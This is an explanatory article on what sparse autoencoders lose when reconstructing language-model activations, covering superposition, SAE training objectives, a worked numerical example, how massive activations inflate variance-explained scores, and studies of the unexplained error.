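# What sparse autoencoders lose from a model's activations, and whether the loss can be avoided

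## What does a sparse autoencoder do to an activation, and what could be lost?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates one of the larger network's internal vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that a person can interpret each direction as one concept, such as French text or legal language. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internal parts to work out what it computes. Many studies of SAEs have appeared in a short time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 from language processing alone.

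In practice, the autoencoder's copy of an activation is missing some of the original vector, and some of what remains is spread over many directions, which makes it hard to interpret. How much this matters and whether it can be fixed depend on where the loss comes from.

### Activations and the directions in them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation, for each token. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often work on the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open research model, and 768 in GPT-2 small.

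Reading those entries one at a time is of little use. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that if you scrambled the coordinates of such a space with a linear map and undid the scrambling in the weights that follow, you would have an identical model with entirely different coordinates. So researchers look for meaningful directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that such directions exist. In the form that matters for SAEs, the hypothesis is that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, with only a few features present at once. A feature here is a property or variable that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

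Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give some evidence for this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added a vision network's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its representation of a picture with both. The effect held up statistically over ten further examples, and it was absent when they added raw pixels instead.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute. They argue that the claim is only testable for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, when simple linear classifiers were applied to the activations of a model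 trained on the board game Othello, they could tell black pieces from white only 62 to 75% of the time, but could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99% of the time. The model did represent the board linearly, but using a different feature from the one people had first tried. The hypothesis also has no agreed wording. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that "linear" can mean that each feature has one direction or that features add and scale as vectors do, and treats these as different claims.

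### Superposition

If features are directions, a space of d dimensions can hold many more than d of them, provided that the directions may overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. In their smallest demonstration, they trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

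When features overlap, a reading taken along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two features, each either on or off, share a single number h, which equals the first minus the second. A decoder that treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are on. If each is on 5% of the time, independently, that decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best purely linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A linear decoder can therefore miss half of a feature's variance even when the activation contains enough information to recover most of it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes this gap by distinguishing linear representation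 from linear accessibility.

Superposition can also destroy information before an SAE is applied. Shi and colleagues put three feature directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A single active feature can be recovered perfectly, but if all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

### The equations

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition with the help of sparsity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, state the aim plainly: learn a dictionary of directions such that every feature of the network has a near-identical direction in it. Write x for the activation, a vector of d numbers. The encoder turns it into a code z of m numbers:

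z = σ(Wx + c)

W is a learned matrix, c a learned vector of offsets, and σ a rule that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder is linear and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where b is a fixed offset and each aᵢ is an atom, the direction in activation space that belongs to latent i. All the atoms together form the dictionary. Training adjusts everything at once to lower, on average over many tokens,

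‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term penalizes latent activity, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Cunningham and colleagues fix every atom at length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the atoms longer and the latent values smaller.

The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

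- An L1 SAE uses the loss above with a ReLU encoder, which replaces negative values with zero. The charge also drags down the values of latents that ought to be on, an effect called shrinkage.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input, zeroes the others, and needs no charge at all.
- A JumpReLU SAE zeroes each latent that falls below a learned threshold and leaves the others at full value, so the number of active latents varies from token to token.

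Two numbers, L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), summarise the result. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, which for TopK is k. FVU is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. That variance is the error from always guessing the mean activation, so an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean, and an FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction. Some papers instead report variance explained, which is one minus FVU.

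### One activation by hand

Take a model with three-dimensional activations and an SAE with four atoms:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Suppose the network stores "French" along the first axis, "legal" along the second and "formal" along the third. The fourth atom blends French and legal. A token from a French contract has the activation x = (2, 4, 1), with squared length 4 + 16 + 1 = 21.

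Suppose the offsets are zero and the encoder takes the dot product of x with each atom. Cunningham and colleagues also use the same matrix for encoder and decoder. The four latents then have values 2, 4, 1 and 4.4. With k = 1, only latent 4 is kept, because its value is the largest. The reconstruction is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.64, 3.52, 0), so the error is (−0.64, 0.48, 1). The error's squared length is 1.64, which is 7.8% of x's squared length of 21.

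With k = 2, the encoder keeps latents 4 and 2, the two largest, and the copy gets much worse. The atoms for both latents contain "legal", so the sum includes it twice.

| Active latents | Their values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | (2.64, 3.52, 0) | 1.64 | 7.8% |
| 4 and 2, values from the encoder | 4.4 and 4 | (2.64, 7.52, 0) | 13.80 | 65.7% |
| 4 and 2, values refitted | 3.33 and 1.33 | (2, 4, 0) | 1.00 | 4.8% |
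| 4 and 3, the best pair | 4.4 and 1 | (2.64, 3.52, 1) | 0.64 | 3.0% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 4 and 1 | (2, 4, 1) | 0 | 0% |

The encoder causes most of the error in the second row. Better values for the same two latents cut the error from 13.80 to 1.00, and a better choice of latents cuts it to 0.64. A trained encoder with its own weights would avoid much of this double counting. The remaining 0.64 comes from the dictionary and the limit of two latents. Atom 4 mixes French and legal in the ratio 3 to 4, but this token has them in the ratio 2 to 4, and no values for two latents can correct the difference. Adding an atom with the right ratio would remove the error for this token, but the next contract will have a different ratio and need its own atom.

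### Wider code, narrow budget

An SAE's code is far longer than the activation it encodes, so the SAE doesn't lose information by squeezing the activation into fewer dimensions, as people who know ordinary autoencoders often assume. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, about 170 for each of the activation's 768 dimensions, and one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

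A wide enough SAE could copy every activation exactly if there were no limit on how many latents could be active together. A ReLU SAE can do this with two atoms per axis, one pointing each way, but up to d latents would be active and they would be no easier to interpret than the original activation. The limit on active latents forces a loss. If at most k can be active, each reconstruction lies in a flat region of at most k dimensions, spanned by the active atoms and shifted by the offset b. Different inputs can use different atoms, so the reconstructions together can span the whole space even though each one uses at most k directions.

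Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d, and that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could also reconstruct perfectly. Such an SAE would have an atom for every point in the space and would reveal no structure. A low FVU is therefore meaningful only at a stated width and sparsity.

### Where something can go missing

The most visible loss is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, the part of the activation that no active atom accounts for. This part is missing only from the autoencoder's description, since the network still has its own activation, and a researcher can compute e exactly. To test a latent, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing its value, decoding, and adding e back, so that any change in the model's behaviour comes from the edit and not from the imperfect reconstruction.

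Information can also become harder to find because of how the code is arranged, even when the reconstruction error is tiny. In the contract example, the best pair of latents reproduces 97% of the squared length of x, yet latents 1 and 2, the ones for French and for legal, are both off. Somebody who searched for French text by watching latent 1 would miss this token. Forcing an exact copy would not fix this under an L1 penalty. Latents 1, 2 and 3 reproduce x with a total penalty of 7, while latents 4, 2 and 3 do so with about 5.67, so training favours the blend. When this happens in real SAEs, researchers call it absorption. A related failure is splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, where a large SAE may have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, although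 the model may use the general category. The information is still in the code, but recovering it by adding the three latents together requires already knowing which ones belong together. This problem is harder for concepts that lie on curves.

Then a person, or more often another language model, has to write a label describing the latent. Cunningham and colleagues scored these labels by having a model predict a latent's values from its label alone, then correlating the predictions with the true values. A label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while "Legal terms and court case references", which sounds just as clear, scored 0.19.

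In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an SAE on one layer of Pythia-160M, and also a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates a layer's computation instead of copying its activations. They had a language model write an explanation for each latent, then replaced the true latent values with values that a second model predicted from the explanations. Pythia then did about as badly as it did with the latents set to zero. Their diagnosis is mostly that false alarms add up across the dictionary. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 should be active. If each label correctly ruled out 99% of the inputs where its latent is off, there would still be roughly 320 false alarms per token, ten times the number of latents that are really on. The labels they tested correctly ruled out around 80%. This loss adds to the others, and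 neither FVU nor L0 measures it.

### Technical, built in, or general

Each kind of loss may be technical, built into the SAE's form, or a general limit. Better training, a better encoder or better measurement removes a technical loss without changing the SAE's form. A loss built into the form follows from describing activations as sparse sums of single directions. A general limit would affect any human-readable description of the network.

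The evidence for a technical loss is the most direct, because we can hold the form fixed, improve one ingredient, and see whether the loss shrinks. Gao and colleagues kept the dictionary and the set of active latents, refitted only the encoder's values, and found that reconstruction improved noticeably. In the L1-style SAEs, refitting mostly raised the values, as we would expect if shrinkage caused the loss. We can test labels the same way. If more detailed explanations bring the predicted latent values close to the true ones, the failure that Paulo and Belrose measured was technical.

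A loss is built into the SAE's form only if it meets two conditions. First, it must remain even with the best dictionary and the best choice of latents, at a sparsity and width where people can still read the code, as the 0.64 did in the example (for that dictionary, at least). Second, it must shrink under another description that is about equally readable but isn't restricted to single directions, such as one that treats a whole plane or curve as a unit. Without the second condition, nobody can tell a fault of SAEs from a fault of readable descriptions in general. Losses of arrangement are harder to establish because calling a feature split or absorbed presupposes knowing what the feature was. Experimenters know this for synthetic data, but as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, they have to argue for it in a language model.

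No number of SAE failures can establish a general limit. That would take a proof, such as a counting argument, covering every description that requires no more than a given amount of human attention, or at the very least the same shortfall across methods with little in common. The lost information must also still be present in the network. The three features that cancel to zero are absent from the activation itself, so leaving them out is not a failure of the description.

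Natural language autoencoders, a very different method, turn an activation into ordinary text and then rebuild the activation from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reports 70% of variance explained in its own run, compared with 75% in Anthropic's. So text also leaves out a good deal, at least so far. But these are early results from trained systems, and the post attributes the difference to Anthropic's larger dataset. That is consistent with a technical loss, which better training can reduce.

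## How much of the activation is missing, and do the usual scores show it?

Researchers usually report two scores for an SAE, and both can exceed 98% while a large part of the activation is missing. The first, variance explained, compares the reconstruction with the activation. The second is based on how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Each score depends on a baseline, and a poor baseline can give a mediocre SAE a nearly perfect score.

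### Scores based on the model's predictions

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. To test an SAE, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers, and record the new loss. The new loss can reveal damage that FVU misses, because a small error in a direction that later layers use may do more harm than a large error elsewhere.

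Raw losses are hard to compare, so many papers convert them into a fraction called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, define it as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's ordinary loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't raise the loss, and 0 means it raises the loss as much as zeros do.

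Replacing activations with zeros is a very weak baseline. The residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so zeroing it ruins the model's predictions. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2.5 and zeroing raises it to 12.5. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.7 then scores 98%, because its increase of 0.2 is small next to the increase of 10 from zeroing.

A high loss-recovered score can hide a large drop in performance. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but inserting it raised GPT-4's loss to that of an ordinary language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

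Both figures describe the same SAE. The compute figure looks much worse because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small rise in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. The compute figure is easier to interpret than loss recovered, but calculating it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that family of models, and outsiders often don't know this. It also doesn't show which of the model's abilities suffered.

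### Would a wider dictionary close the gap?

In the same 2024 work, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to the results. With their coefficients rounded, and m for the number of latents, it is

FVU ≈ 0.61 · k^0.26 · m^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

Doubling the dictionary size m cuts the left term by about 11% with 32 active latents and by about 14% with 128. The right term does not depend on m. It is about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128, so according to the fit, an SAE with 32 active latents would miss about a fifth of the variance however wide it was. If the formula holds up to 16 million latents, the total at that size is about 0.30 for k = 32, and two thirds of that comes from the right term.

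Gao and colleagues were not sure that the fit should include a constant, but adding one made it much better. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress.

The formula describes the widths that people can train, with this training method and with k far below d. Its constant is not a proven lower limit on the error, because an infinitely wide SAE could copy every activation. Trainable widths may also be too small to capture all the concepts in a frontier model, which OpenAI says might take billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues found that at a fixed k, SAEs trained on larger language models needed more latents to reach the same FVU.

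FVU is useful for comparing SAEs within one family. When Gao and colleagues held sparsity fixed and varied only the width, the reconstruction error and the rise in the model's loss closely followed a power law. Comparing FVU across models or layers is much riskier.

### One direction can dominate the score

FVU gives each direction a weight proportional to its variance. This weighting matters because variance is spread unevenly in many language models. A few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce these values, which cause later tokens to attend heavily to the tokens that carry them.

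In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how massive activations affect SAEs in ten open language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. In the middle layers, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on these activations and separately measured how much the SAEs missed of the variance outside PC1, which they call content variance.

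The two error scores have a simple relationship. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the total variance V, so that the variance along PC1 is w₁V and the content variance is (1 − w₁)V. Split the reconstruction error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the total squared error:

FVU_total · V = FVU_PC1 · w₁V + FVU_content · (1 − w₁)V

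Dividing by V gives

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

The SAEs reproduced PC1 so well that less than 0.3% of the total error lay along it. Dropping that term leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, w₁ is 0.99888, so the ratio should be 1/0.00112, or about 893. The SAE's total FVU was 0.00037, so it explained 99.96% of the variance. Multiplying 0.00037 by 893 gives a predicted content FVU of 0.33. Delisle and Tan directly measured a content FVU of 0.330 and a ratio of 891.5.

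An SAE that reproduced the first principal component perfectly and learned nothing else about Qwen's activations would have scored 99.89%. Everything the real SAE learned about the content changed the score by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The table gives their results on held-out text for nine of the models. The last two columns show the effect of one remedy, removing PC1 from the SAE's input.

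| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with remedy | Reduction in content error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.7% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
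| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.8% |

The SAEs had still learned a good deal about the content. Delisle and Tan compared them with a simpler method that describes each token by its 64 largest principal components outside PC1. On GPT-2, the SAE missed 14% of the content variance, while the simpler method missed 36%.

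An SAE also can't safely ignore PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value in Qwen with a constant average, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But the information the model needs from PC1 can be very simple. In GPT-2, a constant average raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73, while using the average for each token position brought it back to within 0.004 of the original. An SAE for GPT-2 therefore has to reproduce PC1, but most of its score comes from reproducing a quantity that depends on little more than position.

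*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a small independent experiment from February 2026, found that the score was similarly inflated across model sizes. At a middle layer with k = 8, variance explained rose from 81% for Pythia-70M to 96% for Pythia-410M, but the loss with the reconstruction in place was worse for the larger model, relative to its ordinary loss. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, so an error of the same size lowered the score much less.

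The worsening loss is weaker evidence. The confidence intervals overlapped, and when the author retrained the SAEs for k = 32 on ten times as much text, the larger model did better. Variance explained can also change little when the loss improves a lot. With more training on Pythia-70M at k = 8, variance explained rose only from 81% to 86%, while the increase in loss caused by the SAE halved from 66% to 33%.

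### Why each training run builds PC1 from different atoms

PC1 also distorts the search for important latents. A common way to find them is to set one latent at a time to zero and measure how much the model's loss rises. In GPT-2, removing a single latent can raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 17%. The latents with the largest effects were less likely than random ones to reappear when Delisle and Tan trained a second SAE on the same data from a different random start, although we would expect them to appear every time. Of the top 50, 47 had no close match in the second SAE, meaning no atom with a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents picked at random.

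The explanation is geometric. Take an activation of 100v, where v is the unit vector along PC1. One atom pointing along v, with a latent value of 100, reproduces it exactly. So do these two atoms, each with a value of 100:

0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u

Here u is any unit vector at right angles to v. The v parts add up to 100v and the u parts cancel. The atoms can also be at other angles to v, as long as the latent values change to match. TopK training limits how many latents are active but does not penalize their size, so it does not favor one exact solution over another, and the result depends on the random initialization. In the trained SAEs, each model had between 38 and 106 atoms that helped rebuild PC1, and almost none of them recurred in other runs.

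Setting one of the two latents to zero changes the reconstruction to 50v plus or minus 87u, so the model receives a large component along u that was never in its activation. To test whether this was the source of the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lay outside PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this alone caused 88 to 100% of the average damage. These latents therefore seemed important mostly because removing them disrupted a cancellation, which is little evidence of whether they represent concepts the model uses.

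An L1 penalty removes the tie because the two slanted atoms' latent values sum to 200, while the single aligned atom needs only 100. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Much disagreement between runs remains among lower-ranked latents, so it must have other causes too.

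### What removing PC1 gains

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This requires one extra number per token. In the models where the most important latents had recurred unusually rarely, the share that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers who already have a trained SAE can get a similar benefit by excluding atoms that overlap with PC1 from the importance ranking.

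Reconstruction improved substantially only in Qwen, where content error fell by 33.9%. In the other eight models in the table, it fell by 0.8 to 4.9%.

The number of latents taken up by PC1 helps explain the difference. On tokens with massive activations, which made up only 1 to 3% of the text, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had atoms that overlapped with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the count was about 3 for the GPT-2 SAE and 1 for the Pythia SAE, but 27 for the Qwen SAE. Removing PC1 therefore freed a large share of the Qwen SAE's active latents on every token. When Delisle and Tan cut k to 63 to compensate for the extra number, Qwen kept 99.4% of the improvement, so the extra number was not the reason for the gain.

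The effect on Qwen's predictions was similar. Inserting the standard SAE raised the model's loss by 0.115, and inserting the new one raised it by 0.065, which is 44% less. In the other models, the increase was 0.6% to 10.6% smaller with the new SAE.

The evidence that the new latents are more useful is mixed. Automatically written labels predicted the top latents better in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The performance of classifiers that used 20 latents to recognise properties such as a review's sentiment changed by less than one percentage point on average.

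These SAEs were also small and trained on little data. Each had four atoms per dimension of the activation, or 3,072 for GPT-2, whereas Gao and colleagues used up to 131,072 for the same model. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens. The content errors in the table can therefore be reduced. In a separate test on GPT-2, doubling the number of atoms cut the content error from 14.9% to 13.1%, and doubling k to 128 cut it to 11.3%.

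The size of the distortion also depends on the layer and on which tokens are included. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance. Leaving out the first token of each text cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen.

### Better reconstruction does not guarantee better latents

A better reconstruction score may not mean more useful latents, even after the score is corrected. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and compared them on eight measures. These included loss recovered, whether a single latent can detect a known concept, how much absorption occurs, and whether zeroing a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others.

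The rankings often differed. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones so that general concepts keep their own latents, reconstructed slightly worse than TopK SAEs. Yet on Gemma-2-2B they scored best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Raising the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved both loss recovered and the scores for automatic labels. It also increased absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. In most designs, it made a concept harder to remove by zeroing a fixed number of latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into more pieces. They conclude that good reconstruction at a given sparsity is necessary but not sufficient.

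Their other measures have problems too. They cover only concepts for which researchers have labelled data, and the Matryoshka advantage in removing concepts did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks six of the measures on synthetic activations built from about 16,000 known features. According to Delisle and Tan, it found that several measures were noisy and that some failed to track how well an SAE recovered the true features. Noise may therefore explain some of the disagreement with reconstruction scores, but probably not all of it, since Matryoshka SAEs led by 30 to 40% on absorption and concept removal.

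### How much of the success or failure is an artefact?

The near-perfect reconstruction scores are largely an artefact of PC1. Ranking SAEs by variance explained can even put the worse one first, as Delisle and Tan found in a comparison on Qwen. They trained one SAE on whitened activations, rescaling the principal components beforehand to have more nearly equal variance. This SAE had 39% less content error than the standard one and did less harm to the model's predictions, but its total FVU was 2.4 times as high.

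The artefact does not affect every published score. Gao and colleagues scale each activation to length one before measuring the error, which stops a few huge vectors from dominating. When Delisle and Tan tested one of that team's GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original units but only 1.03 times after scaling. Massive activations therefore probably did not produce the constant in the GPT-4 scaling law, although nobody outside OpenAI can check this on GPT-4. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, content FVU was typically about twice total FVU.

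Some of the apparent failure is also an artefact. The most important latents of two runs match poorly mostly because there are many ways to reconstruct the first principal component, and the mismatch largely disappears once that component is removed.

Delisle and Tan also found missing content in released SAEs much larger than their own. OpenAI's 131,072-latent dictionary for GPT-2 left 15% of the content variance unexplained with 32 active latents, and Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, left 32 to 44% unexplained with about the same number. Wider dictionaries left less unexplained within each collection, so widening the dictionary can avoid part of this loss. Whether the rest could ever fit into a sparse code depends on what it consists of.

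## What is in the part that is missing?

A researcher who wants to understand the model can safely ignore the error if it is random noise, but the loss is serious if the error contains concepts that the model uses. To find out which is the case, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector e = x − x̂ in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that a simple formula can predict much of the error from the activation, and that in some layers the part it can't predict hardly shrinks as the dictionary gets wider.

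### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used existing SAEs from other teams: Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. Since the dropped tokens include the first token of every text, massive activations and the dominant principal component should distort these results less than they distort many published scores.

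They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the other 97,000. R² below is the share of the target's variance that a regression predicts on the test activations.

One regression predicts the squared length of each token's error from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Its R² was mostly between 70 and 95%, but lower in the first few and last few layers. A researcher can therefore estimate how large the SAE's error will be on a token by projecting the activation onto a fixed direction. Simpler predictors, including the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's own loss, did worse in most layers.

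This is surprising because a squared length is not normally a linear function of a vector. Engels and colleagues suggest that a linear function works here because the error is itself largely a sum of features. Suppose the error contains two features at right angles, "French", which has strength 3 whenever it is on, and "legal", which has strength 2. The squared length of the error is 9 with French alone, 4 with legal alone and 13 with both. The error's dot product with a fixed vector, 3 along French and 2 along legal, gives the same three values. If the strengths vary or the directions overlap, the match is only approximate, but it can stay close as long as few features are on together.

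Another regression predicts the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix B. Its R² varied much more, from 15 to 72%, and was lower for SAEs with wider dictionaries or more active latents. The predicted error had a cosine of about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain this success. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if B were only adding the missing length back, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1.

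The R² for the error vector is an average over its coordinates, each weighted equally. Shi and colleagues point out that a value of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that B predicts half of the error's total variance.

### Linear error, nonlinear error and absent features

Engels and colleagues use B to split the error in two. The linear error is Bx, the part that the matrix predicts. The nonlinear error is what remains, e − Bx. (Their regression also includes a constant, which the formulas here leave out.) They measure the size of the nonlinear error with a variant of FVU:

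FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

Nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance still unexplained after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction. If an SAE misses 30% of the variance and the predicted error accounts for half of that, its nonlinear FVU is 0.15.

The contract example from earlier shows why the split might be informative. Suppose the SAE had no atom for "formal", which the model stores along the third axis. The error would always include the third coordinate of x, and a matrix that keeps the third coordinate and zeroes the others would predict that part exactly. A feature that the SAE hasn't learned therefore tends to show up as linear error. But the double counting of "legal" happens only when two particular latents are the largest, so no single matrix can predict it on every token.

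At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, growing the dictionary by orders of magnitude at a fixed number of active latents reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear FVU about constant. Engels and colleagues conclude that the features a wider SAE would pick up must be in the linear error, and they call this part of the error absent features.

To estimate its size, they fitted a power law with a constant to the total FVU at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active latents. With m for the number of latents, the fit is

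FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

The table gives the values of this formula for three widths.

| Number of latents | Total FVU | Absent features | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.186 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.186 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.186 |

In the SAE with about 16,000 latents, linear and nonlinear error were roughly equal, each about 0.155 of the variance. The constant is about 0.03 larger than the nonlinear error, and that difference is linear error that would remain at any width.

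The total error can't be smaller than its nonlinear part. If that part still didn't shrink as the autoencoder got wider, the FVU at this layer and sparsity would never fall below about 0.155. The limit estimated from the fit is slightly higher, at 0.186.

There are reasons to be careful with this floor. The nonlinear part was constant only in the two middle layers for which Gemma Scope has the most SAEs. In the four other layers that Engels and colleagues tested this way (5 and 19 in the smaller model, 9 and 31 in the larger), it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, although they had few SAEs for those layers. It also fell when more latents were active, so any floor depends on the sparsity. The constant, like the one in Gao and colleagues' scaling law, is an extrapolation and not a proven limit.

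The pattern also holds for individual tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one fixed number predicts a larger SAE's error well, so larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as SAE size increased, while the nonlinear error stayed mostly the same. This predictability could save researchers money by letting them use a few small training runs to estimate how a new design will scale.

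A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues includes a table of published measurements of what SAEs and related methods leave unexplained, and this fit is the only peer-reviewed entry. But the fit used SAEs from 2024. Newer designs such as Matryoshka SAEs divide concepts among latents differently, and they may have a different split between linear and nonlinear error.

### How different are the two parts?

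If the linear error consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet and the nonlinear error doesn't, a new SAE should do much better on the linear part. Engels and colleagues tested this on the 16,000-latent SAE, where the two parts were about the same size. They trained a new SAE on each part, using about 100 million tokens, until the scores stopped improving. The SAE for the linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one for the nonlinear error reached about 0.59.

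They also had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, label 1,000 random latents from each new SAE. The labels predicted where the latents were active about five percentage points more accurately for the SAE trained on the linear error than for the one trained on the nonlinear error.

Another test applied the length regression to 329 SAEs. If a vector is a sum of nearly orthogonal features from the activation, a weighted sum of the activation's entries should predict the vector's squared length. The prediction was almost perfect for the activation itself, and notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

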